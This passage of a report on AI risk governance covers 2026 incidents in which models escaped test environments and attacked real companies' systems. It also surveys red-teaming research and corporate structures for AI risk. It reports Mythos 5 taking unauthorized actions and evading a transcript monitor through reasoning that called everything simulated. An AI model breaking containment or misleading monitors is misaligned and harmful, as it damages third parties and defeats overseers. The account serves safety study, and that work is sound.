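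Because the companies used the same supplier, a fault at one meant that the others might have it too. Irregular explained that human error had given a fictional company a name that matched a real internet address, and that some test environments had unintended internet access. Google found out within days of Anthropic's message to Irregular, probably because of it. If so, OpenAI's decision to publish its own incident led indirectly to the discovery of Google's. This is a good reason to disclose such incidents even when no law requires it.

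OpenAI later had another containment problem when a research model gained limited internet access, and it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its frontier training now runs without live internet access, which is mainly a security remedy. After its own incidents, Anthropic had also stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models. For several weeks it suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Those training tasks also need attention if the incidents are read as alignment failures, since they may have taught the models to persist whatever the consequences.

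### The European inquiries

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission's AI Office some documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The office asked, for example, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

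These subjects closely match the security and operations readings. None directly concerns why a model would discount evidence that its surroundings were real, although a good external evaluation could examine this. The European Commission did address the question of control on 9 October, when it convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers on what it calls "incidents of loss of control of models".

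The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

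The main legal dispute is over the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers say this exemption means the Commission has no authority over the incidents, but it does not cover testing "in real world conditions". Claude did reach real systems, though nobody had planned a real-world test, and the Act's definition of one seems to assume a deliberate trial. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

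*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had already warned researchers not to assume that the exceptions would protect them. If the exemption covers these incidents, the Act could apply to a released model that harms one customer but not to an unreleased model that attacks several strangers. If it does not, companies may become more cautious about the tests that reveal dangerous abilities. That could make models less safe, unless the Commission penalizes poor containment without discouraging testing.

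### Remedies that a single reading would miss

Sealing test environments might not solve the problem, though a company that accepted only the security reading might think it would. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no accidental opening to close. Mythos 5 also tried to get out of its restricted environment in about 60% of runs when Anthropic simulated ordinary programming and data work.

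Security monitoring can depend on the alignment diagnosis. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it also read the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A security team that did not know about the biased reasoning could have installed this monitor and trusted it. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

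Treating the break-ins only as an alignment problem would be just as inadequate. In a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. The simulation software was designed to provoke such actions, so the rates in normal use are probably much lower. Still, training is not reliable enough to be the only safeguard when a model is connected to real companies' systems. Better training also would not have helped the victims discover that someone had been in their systems.

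If Anthropic had treated the incidents only as a supplier's failure, it could have replaced Irregular or tightened its contract. Neither step would have prevented a breakout like OpenAI's, in which the models exploited a flaw that nobody knew about. A purely legal response might have got the victims notified and perhaps led to a fine, but lawyers would have needed engineers and alignment researchers to say what the company should change.

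The alignment investigation also led Anthropic to re-examine a product decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. The version without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, so Anthropic released the version without them. As with OpenAI's flattering update, people's preference for a model outweighed weak signs of a problem. Anthropic now calls the choice a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. A company that had closed the case in July as a configuration error would have had no reason to revisit that choice.

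## What red teams find depending on who is in them and what they are told

The hacking tests that went wrong in 2026 measured one kind of ability. Most red teams look for a wider range of failures, so a good one could catch harms that the security, privacy and legal departments all overlook. But testers choose what to type from what their instructions mention and what occurs to them.

### What users complain about and what red teams test

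*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared red teams' conversations with ones that real users had flagged. The researchers, who worked at Google, first ran their own exercise in January 2024, in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a language model and tried to make it break safety rules. Each tester received a random set of instructions that named the rule to break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group. Testers chose their own topics.

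For the comparison, the researchers added conversations from Anthropic's crowdworkers, from a three-day public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023, and from users who had flagged a chatbot's behaviour in 2023. They took 3,000 to 4,000 conversations from each source. Software sorted the conversations by content into 20 clusters, which reviewers then named. The table shows six of the clusters.

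| Subject | Flagged by users | Anthropic crowdworkers | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Personal and financial data | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% |
| Gender and race bias | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
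| Medicine and wellness | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% |

Advice was the most common subject in the flagged conversations, but the red teams rarely covered it. That gap could matter a great deal, because chatbots that gave personal advice caused some of the worst problems at Replika and OpenAI.

The testers and users had different tasks, so their results do not show that red teamers cannot think of asking for advice. STAR assigned many testers to look for hate speech and stereotypes, so its high figure for bias mostly reflects those instructions. Users had no such task and could flag an answer just for being useless, such as a recommendation for a restaurant that had closed. The models and dates also differed, and the models may have failed on different subjects. STAR's testers could not upload files, which probably helps explain why none of their conversations fell into the cluster on images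 and software. The sorting software may also have grouped conversations partly by differences in writing style between testers and users.

The cluster names also exaggerate the gap. Two other clusters partly concern advice or recommendations, though one of them includes sexual content and requests to edit text as well. If all three count as advice, the share is 34% for flagged conversations and between 6% and 8% for each red team. The flagged share is then still about four to six times as large, compared with more than twenty times when only the single advice cluster is counted.

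Despite these problems, the comparison shows that a developer who relied on any of the three red teams would have had few examples of the conversations that annoyed users most. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the exercises fully overlapped with the flagged conversations. This is another harm that nobody looked for, though the cause may be the instructions testers received more than who the testers were.

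Flagged conversations also leave out some failures, because users only flag answers they dislike. Many people who tried OpenAI's flattering update preferred it, and people are unlikely to complain about a chatbot that has confirmed their delusions. A company that designed its red-team exercises around user complaints would test more of its chatbot's advice, but it could still miss sycophancy.

### Members of a group as testers and as judges

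STAR also made a comparison closer to an experiment on who should do the testing. When the instructions named a demographic group to target, members of that group carried out about half of the attacks and outsiders carried out the rest. The researchers expected members to know the stereotypes about their own group better. But members got the model to break the targeted rule in 26% of attempts, and outsiders in 29%. Counting breaches of any rule, members succeeded in 41% of attempts and outsiders in 35%. Chance could easily explain the first difference and might well explain the second.

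Membership made more difference when people judged finished conversations. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper's table gives 39% and its text gives 30%. Neither figure fits well with the separate results for hate speech and stereotypes. Outsiders found violations in 41% of the conversations on each topic, so their overall rate should also be about 41%. The true gap may therefore be only about four percentage points. The difference was clearest for hate speech, where members found violations in 50% of conversations and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be chance.

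The judges' written reasons suggest that members and outsiders were looking for somewhat different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and they were more willing to excuse an answer that came with a disclaimer. When two judges disagreed strongly, a third read both sets of reasons and gave another verdict, and the researchers kept all three verdicts. This is slower than a majority vote, but it preserves an objection that only one person raised.

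For hate speech, a company may gain more by changing who judges the transcripts than by changing who writes the prompts. This result may not hold for other harms. STAR used medical professionals to judge medical conversations and professional fact-checkers to judge those on public affairs, but it did not compare them with lay judges. Whoever the judges are, they can only flag problems in conversations that testers thought to have.

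### Changing only the instructions

STAR's comparison did not separate the effects of people, tasks and models, so it could not show how much the instructions mattered. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of instructions in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on manual testing, and found that the instructions had little in common. Some told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single area of risk and divided it into categories. Their length ranged from one line to more than 500 words.

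The researchers then took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to ask for physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, from the broad type of harm down to one specific example. This produced 45 versions. The same model wrote 100 attacks for each version and sent them to five target models. Of the 22,500 total attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Another model graded the answers.

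About 17% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers estimated that a typical change in the type of harm named shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change in the target model shifted them by about 1.31. Upward shifts of those sizes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

Both shifts are small, but they are strikingly similar in size. One company's red team may therefore succeed more often than another's because it was looking for a different harm, not because the company's model is weaker. Both estimates are rough, since they rest on three types of harm and five target models. The instructions, the type of harm and the target model together explained only about 10% of the variation in results, so individual attacks differed much more than these averages suggest.

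More specific instructions did not reliably help attackers succeed. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% when attackers were told only the broad type of harm to 12.5% when they were given a specific example. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level of detail, then rose to 22.7% with a specific example. One likely reason the physical harm rate fell is that developers have trained their models hardest against a few notorious physical dangers, so attackers given one of these as an example attempt what the models are best at resisting.

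Testers succeeded more often when their instructions included worked examples of harm (21.7% against 14.4% without them) and less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1% against 18.7%). A company that adds careful definitions to make its testers consistent might therefore find fewer failures. But the examples and definitions were already part of the original five sets of instructions, so other differences between the sets could explain these results.

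The simulations involved no human testers, which limits what they show about departments. A program told to look for physical harm will look for it, but a person might get bored, ignore the order and discover that the chatbot is encouraging a delusion. The study also measured how often attacks on the named harm succeeded, not how many other harms turned up. Its conclusion that coverage is a design decision therefore follows partly from how the researchers built the test. Still, the conclusion is consistent with the experiments in which managers saw a broader range of problems when researchers encouraged them to.

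Feffer and colleagues recommend that companies publish their red teams' instructions, or at least describe them, along with the results. This seems right, because if a company reports that its red team found little psychological harm, outsiders need to know whether anyone asked the team to look for it.

### How much time testers get, and whose questions they borrow

Human red teams differ in their resources as well as their backgrounds. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Crowdworkers and members of the public, who usually had 30 to 50 minutes per task, concentrated on harms that were easy to produce. Specialists chose different risks and explored them in more detail, and in two of the exercises testing lasted six or seven months.

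The specialists had far more time than the crowd, so their training may not fully explain the difference. A crowd with open-ended instructions and several months to work might also have found complicated harms, but none of the six exercises was set up this way. Payment and scoring can also affect what testers find, because a tester who earns points for each failure has good reason to repeat one that works.

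All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers made changes instead, and often published too little for outsiders to tell whether the changes worked. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicting interests may keep employees from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders may recommend it but lack the power to insist. Meta's child-safety staff and OpenAI's testers also lacked that power, and adding a psychologist to a red team would not have given it to them.

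The review also proposes questions for organizers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including what blind spots the team's composition might create and who is in charge of fixing what the team finds. These questions are useful, but a team may have trouble identifying its own blind spots.

Researchers who build collections of test prompts also influence results, because other people reuse those collections. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused such collections. Twenty saw red teaming as searching a vast number of possible prompts for ones that cause a failure, while the other two saw it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or self-contradiction.

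The paper attributes the split to academic discipline, with the search view coming from reinforcement learning and the detection view from language processing. This is doubtful, because 14 of the 22 participants said they were experts in language processing or language models, so most of the language specialists must have held the search view. Discipline may have mattered in a different way, since all 22 had a background in computer science. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, though a few had on other projects.

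Nineteen of the 22 people tested only single prompts. Single prompts work for testing whether a model answers or refuses a request for dangerous instructions, but not for testing whether a companion chatbot becomes more manipulative over weeks. The two people who saw red teaming as detection were among the three who studied longer conversations, but they may have done so because they had chosen dialogue as their subject, rather than because of their view of red teaming.

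Ten participants reused existing collections of prompts and usually accepted the definitions of harm that came with them. One selected mostly prompts about illegal activity because he thought they were the most important and straightforward, and gave less weight to fake news about celebrities. That choice is reasonable for one project, but if a hundred later projects borrow the same prompts, a harm that one researcher left out for convenience can be missing from all of them without anyone on those projects having decided to ignore it.

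### Pressure on red teams in China

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives a better picture of what happens after a red team finds something. It is based on interviews in China with 17 people from technology companies, universities and government projects. Most were testers, and the others included engineers, a product manager and a risk management expert.

Testers described the job differently depending partly on their employer. The two who worked for outside testing firms described it mainly as acting like a hacker to find security flaws. Employees of technology companies also talked about how a system responds and how people react to it. But two people are very few, and one of them noticed a different sort of harm despite his focus on security, mentioning a survey which found that elderly people who receive false information from such a system are unlikely to trust it again.

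Few of the testers used research on users. When interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, their answers ranged from teenagers to easily misled people to "only consumers" of the company's own shopping platform. Some companies brought in specialists, but this did not always solve the problem. For example, psychologists helped design one therapy chatbot, but assessment questionnaires that worked in a clinic confused or irritated people when a chatbot sent them. The psychologists understood distress but had less experience of how people behave with a machine.

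Official lists narrowed some of the tests. The risk-management expert invited to test a government project's chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. His task was to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. At a social media company, four testers divided a list of keywords among themselves and discussed little else. A chatbot could pass such a test and still tell a lonely teenager to avoid his friends, because each word in that advice is harmless on its own. The theory of legal compliance describes a similar pattern, in which a broad duty can be reduced to filling out a form.

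Testing usually began late. Eleven participants described red teaming that started after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. By then, a serious finding meant delay and expensive changes. One tester recalled an exercise against a larger blue team (the system's defenders). On the fifth day, his boss hinted that the testers should let the blue team win. In another project, testers showed that they could interfere with a weather-prediction system and that the defenders had no way to stop them. One of the testers said managers were furious and ordered the attacks to end.

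The testers in the weather project had found the flaw and their managers knew about it, so a wider choice of testers would have made little difference. The interviews do not show whether the managers accepted the risk permanently or fixed the system later, or whether they told the system's eventual users about the flaw.

Red teams often had little standing to resist such pressure. One government project assigned six junior testers to face 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of pornographic output to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Who ends up on a red team may therefore depend on who is cheap, junior or unable to refuse, as well as who has the right skills.

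Commercial pressure explains much of this more directly than departmental habits do. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company would aim to be the second least compliant firm in AI safety, so that regulators would leave it alone. Small companies also had fewer people and computers to spare for testing.

The interviews cover only the testers' side, and more than half of the testers had less than a year's experience. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and referrals, so the sample may include an unusual number of people with complaints. China's rules on political content probably make keyword lists more common there than elsewhere. Late testing and worries about delay are less likely to be specific to China, since OpenAI also had to choose between acting on its testers' doubts and releasing a finished product.

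### Software that imitates different testers

A company that has difficulty hiring a varied red team could ask a language model to imitate one. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave a model descriptions of invented people and had it rewrite test prompts as each person might. Some personas were what the researchers called red-teaming experts, meaning people with relevant skills or strong motives, and others were ordinary users. The researchers wrote four personas themselves, and in other tests a model invented personas to suit each prompt.

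The table shows average results across six target models. A higher variety score means the prompts overlap less in wording.

| Simulated tester | Successful attacks | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist ("expert") | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor (user) | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts invented by a model | 22.3% | 0.632 |
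| Users invented by a model | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas made attacks succeed more often, while model-generated personas of ordinary users mainly made the wording more varied. A company that judged its red team only by success rate would probably drop the ordinary-user personas, which could be a mistake if their prompts were closer to what real customers type.

We can learn little from these results about whether people with different jobs look for different harms. Every simulated tester started from prompts in a standard collection, which already specified the harm to seek, and the persona changed how the request was worded. Prompts with very different wording can still ask for the same dangerous instructions. Deng and colleagues warn that their personas only approximate real people and can be stereotypical.

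The researchers also watched 11 industry practitioners write personas and use them to test a model. Ten of them based at least one persona on themselves. These personas usually included hobbies and personal background, while the fictional ones had more professional skills. Participants were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when they wrote as themselves, and one said that writing "I" felt too close. Employees asked to test a product from their own experience may therefore have more realistic conversations but hold back, so it could help to ask for both kinds of persona.

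Every participant was surprised by some of the prompts their own personas produced, and several got useful ideas even from unrealistic ones. This suggests using such tools to help human testers when they run out of ideas, which is much less risky than replacing a psychologist with a model's simulation of one.

### The dispute over security methods

Researchers disagree about which profession AI red teams should learn from. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should become a branch of computer security testing. Security testers have decades of experience, agreed rules on what an exercise may touch, and established ways to report what they find. Real attackers also use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it is in the AI model or in the ordinary software around it.

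The paper compares 99 publications on AI red teaming with 69 on security red teaming as evidence that the two fields have diverged. None of the security publications described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI publications reported preparatory stages that are routine in security, such as agreeing the terms of the exercise or scanning the system for weak points. Published papers may not reflect what companies do in private, but the absence of any examples on either side is still evidence worth taking seriously.

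The break-ins of 2026 strengthen this case, because they exposed faults in both the test environments and the models. (The same events also count against one of the paper's judgements, that misaligned systems either posed very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios.)

Researchers on the other side want testing to take in more of the people and circumstances around a model, an approach they call sociotechnical. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that red teams need varied backgrounds and specialist knowledge, especially in education, healthcare and employment, where harm may emerge gradually. It recommends adding members of the public to expert teams. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues object that the security tradition treats harm as the work of a hostile person, which leaves out the everyday problems people have when they use a chatbot as its maker intended. OpenAI's sycophantic update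 is a good example of such a problem.

The two camps overlap. Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and Hoda Heidari co-wrote both the paper that favours security methods and the 2024 review, which called for more involvement by marginalized groups. Sinha and colleagues accept that security testing has traditionally concentrated on harm to organizations, and they advise security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harm. But they recommend this only if such risks are among the goals of the exercise, so, as with Mastercard's privacy team, someone must think of the harm before the specialists are brought in.

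Much of the disagreement is about which harms are definite enough to test for. The 2024 review sorted 104 research papers by whether people broadly agree that the harm is unacceptable. Sixty-nine papers dealt with contested harms, such as hate speech, and only 19 with harms that nearly everyone would condemn, such as leaks of private data. (Fourteen covered both and two covered neither.) Feffer and colleagues thought the contested harms were getting too much attention. A red team that focused less on them would get clearer results, but it would lean towards security and privacy, because people agree much more about leaks than about when encouragement becomes flattery.

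Microsoft's experience suggests that a red team needs both approaches. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes "responsible AI" harms as pervasive but difficult to measure. It also says that language models amplify existing security risks and create new ones, and that human judgement remains crucial even with automated tools. Red teams may leave out some harms because they are hard to measure. A tester can show a leaked password in one message but may need hundreds of conversations to show that users are becoming dependent on a model.

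Security methods could help even the testers who care least about hackers. If the Chinese testers had agreed written terms with their managers before an exercise, a boss might have found it harder to change the aim on the fifth day. A formal process for reporting faults would also leave a record of who knew about them. But security methods can't determine which harms to test for, so even a well-run exercise will miss flattery if nobody is looking for it.

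*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes that teams from several professions examine a product from the first idea until its retirement, beginning with whether the problem needs AI at all. Technical staff would look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for conflicts of values, and specialists in the product's field for effects on real users. Starting earlier would make findings easier to act on. Dividing the work this way could create new silos, though, if each expert examined only one part and nobody was responsible for harms that didn't belong to any single part.

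### No experiment compares the professions

No published experiment appears to have given the same system to security engineers, lawyers, psychologists and safety researchers and counted what each group found. Such an experiment would make the dispute easier to settle. The closest studies brought different professions together but did not separate the results by profession.

In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, a group of 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals worked in teams on real clinical cases. They wrote 376 different prompts, and 20.1% of the answers were inappropriate. The testers sorted these answers under safety, privacy, accuracy and bias, a wider range of harms than most security tests cover. Because the professions worked together, the published figures do not show whether the doctors noticed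 dangerous advice that the engineers missed, or whether the engineers were quicker to spot privacy problems.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger exercise, a public test connected with NIST that took place in the United States in autumn 2024 and enrolled 457 people. The organizers had invited AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers, ethicists and policymakers, among others. The 30 highest scorers qualified for a second exercise at a security conference. A separate exercise in Singapore tested for bias across nine countries and languages. The paper argues that such variety among participants is valuable but gives no results by profession.

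A direct comparison would not need a huge sample. If 20% of security engineers and 40% of psychologists would notice that a chatbot flatters distressed users, an experiment with about 80 people from each profession would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Half of each group could receive open-ended instructions and the other half a list of harms to consider, but the experiment would need considerably more people to tell whether the list closed the gap between professions.

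The answer would affect whom a company should hire. As an invented example, suppose a security engineer had a 5% chance of noticing the flattery and a psychologist had a 40% chance. If they all worked independently, the chance that at least one person would notice it would be 40% for ten engineers and 64% for two psychologists. Ten engineers with the same training would probably do worse than that, because they would tend to try the same things. If a one-line instruction raised each engineer's chance to 40%, the company could avoid hiring psychologists for this purpose.

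The organizers of the American exercise might already have some of the data, if they recorded each participant's profession. But the exercise told participants which failures to cause. They had to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make mistakes, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Its records could show which profession was best at causing these failures, but not which would have thought to look for them.

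## Proposals for a single office in charge of AI risk

A red team can find a fault and still have nobody to report it to. One proposed remedy is a single office in charge of every AI risk in a company. Two alternatives leave the work with existing departments, supervised either by a committee or by separate layers of risk staff and auditors.

Suppose a man writes to a company's support desk about his sister. She talks to the company's chatbot for six hours a day and has stopped seeing her friends, because the chatbot keeps agreeing that they never cared about her. His complaint involves no attacker, no leaked data and no obvious breach of the law, so it is a hard test for any of the three designs.

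### One complaint, three routes

With a central office, a support worker who receives a complaint about an AI model doesn't have to work out which department should handle it. The office's staff ask to see the conversations behind the complaint, search for similar complaints and rate the problem. If they find 200 more like it, they ask the product team to change the model and later check that the team has done so. But the office can't retrain the model itself, and if its list of risks contains only weapons and hacking, its staff may send the complaint back as a customer-service matter.

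A committee might bring together the heads of security, privacy, legal, product and safety research. The support worker would have to choose which of their departments to send the complaint to, and that department's head would have to put it on the agenda. If that happened, the committee's members would control the staff who could fix the problem, and the privacy head could say at once whether anyone may read the sister's conversations. But each member might reasonably think the complaint belonged to someone else. Several departments can also approve something harmful together, as they did with Meta's chatbot rules.

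The third design comes from banking and other industries. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts it to AI companies. The first line is the research and product teams, which manage the risks of what they build. The second line is risk, legal and compliance staff, who advise those teams and challenge their work. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board of directors.

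Under this design, the product team would receive the brother's complaint and have to handle it. Compliance staff would have written the rules for rating complaints and would watch the totals. Months later, an auditor might pull a batch of closed complaints, find this one and tell the board that the team had closed it too quickly. The weak point is the product team, which may see a customer's six hours a day on the chatbot as a success. Schuett reports a criticism from banking that risk staff may not realize they see only what the operating teams choose to show them.

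A company could combine the designs by putting a central AI risk office in the second line. Schuett advises large technology companies against this because a separate AI team could blur who is responsible. He would rather expand the duties of their existing risk teams, though he acknowledges that those teams mostly deal with threats to the business, such as lawsuits. He also thinks companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety and ethics teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Under this arrangement, the complaint about the sister would go to the staff least likely to understand it.

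### The argument for a new office and the argument for specialists

Sethaphanich and SchianodiCola, in *The case for treating AI governance as a standalone imperative*, an opinion article for IAPP, argue that many companies still manage AI by adding duties to privacy, security and compliance. They expect this to fail as companies use more AI, especially agents, because separate departments can't manage AI's particular risks at scale. Once a company's use of AI passes a certain threshold, they want it to have a central function with its own staff. (One of them works for the software company Credo AI, which would probably gain customers from such a change.)

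The argument for a single office is strongest for harms that fall between departments and weaker for those a department already handles well. If an attacker steals an employee's login, the security team can cancel it within minutes, and a central office would only add a step. Specialists also know which fixes work, and they have to deal with the results.

No such specialist exists for the brother's complaint. A company can leave hacking to its security experts and biology to its biologists, but it has no department for loneliness. The argument for specialists is therefore good for risks a company already recognizes, but it does little to explain how the company would recognize a new one.

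### What 12 developers promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked whether AI developers had adopted any of these structures. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, or policies for managing catastrophic risks. The researchers, who worked at the risk-assessment group SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria. A company scored 0% on any criterion it did not mention, and vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones.

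The median score was 20% for risk governance, which covers who decides, who challenges them and who checks the process. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 7%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 49%. The table shows four of the governance criteria that bear on the three designs.

| What the researchers looked for | Design it fits best | Highest score | Frameworks with 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
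| One function coordinating all AI risk management | Central office | NVIDIA, 50% | 9 |
| An executive in charge of AI risk | Central office | Anthropic, 75% | 8 |
| A management committee for risk | Committee | G42, 90% | At least 9 |
| Internal audit of AI risk | Three lines | Microsoft, 50% | 7 |

No company had a central function that coordinated all its AI risk management. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, got half marks because it mentioned teams with the authority to intervene but did not explain their exact roles. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, has a board made up of its general counsel and its heads of technology risk and responsible AI. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's high scores warrant some caution.

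These scores measure published promises, so a company with good habits and a short document would score badly, while one that breaks its promises can score well. Elon Musk's xAI promised to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a process existed, but could not judge how good it was. Their criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and nobody has shown that copying those industries' structures would catch a chatbot that isolates its users.

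Anthropic ranked first for governance despite scoring zero for a central function, so the ranking doesn't support the case for a single office. The scores for having a process to find previously unknown kinds of risk matter more for the brother's complaint. Nine of the 12 frameworks scored 0%, and the other three scored at most 10%. Meta did better on a related criterion, scoring 50% for regular workshops to look for new threats after release. Under most of these frameworks, an office could comply fully without looking for risks that weren't already on its list.

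### What changed in 2026

The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts judged nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. They are not comparable with SaferAI's because each grade combines governance with three other subjects. The index's notes on each company are more useful here, and the table draws on them for the four companies with the highest grades.

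| Company | Who approves a release | Who can question the decision | Who audits the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Separate internal reviewers and sometimes outsiders | An outside reviewer, about once a year, for procedure only |
| OpenAI | Company leaders | A Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee that can reverse decisions | Outside auditors, for security |
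| Google DeepMind | An unspecified "governance function" | No named body | Nobody named |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer | An internal governance function, and a board with unspecified powers over releases | Nobody named |

Meta changed the most. SaferAI had scored Meta's earlier framework zero on having a risk executive, but in April 2026 Meta made a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for carrying out its risk assessments, so it would probably score higher now. However, the director works under the Chief AI Officer, who also approves releases, so the new post adds expertise but not much independence.

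Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who reviews the company's plans for dealing with dangerous models. An earlier version named three councils. The next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", which the April 2026 update still does not identify. An employee who wants to raise a warning would need to know which body that is.

European rules encourage a structure close to the three lines. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to assign ownership of risks and to have a senior manager monitor the risks, an internal auditor check the process and a board committee oversee it all. Illinois will require large developers to pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance. Both sets of rules are about severe risks, so a company could satisfy them without discussing the man's sister.

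### OpenAI's central risk team

OpenAI came closest to trying a central office, though only for catastrophic risks. Under an early version of its safety framework, OpenAI had a central Preparedness team test models, monitor and forecast risks, and report regularly to a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes that committee as a cross-functional group of company leaders who recommend safeguards.

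TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people now lead the work on different subjects.

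TNW makes a case both for keeping a central team and for splitting it up. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, because its members don't build the models. Splitting it up puts the analysis next to the engineering. But a named team is easy to hold to account, and under the new arrangement the people who judge a risk may sit inside the teams trying to ship the product. In early August, after the reported change, OpenAI slowed its next model because of the model's hacking ability. The company could evidently still delay a model, although it has not said who made the decision.

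### How well these structures work elsewhere

Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75% said their organizations used the three lines, but he found no high-quality study of whether they reduce risk. The nearest evidence is about internal audit alone. One example is a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The survey was small and did not measure whether risk actually fell.

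Critics of the model in banking say that operating teams have usually had more reason to seek profit than to reduce risk. They add that risk staff are too close to those teams and often know too little to challenge them. Another criticism is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett accepts that these weaknesses are real but blames how companies implement the model, a claim that is hard to test if every failure counts as bad implementation.

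Research on banks' risk offices is more encouraging. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found that American banks with stronger and more independent risk management before the 2007–08 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if their chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. Cautious banks may both lend carefully and appoint powerful risk officers, so neither study proves that the risk office caused the better results.

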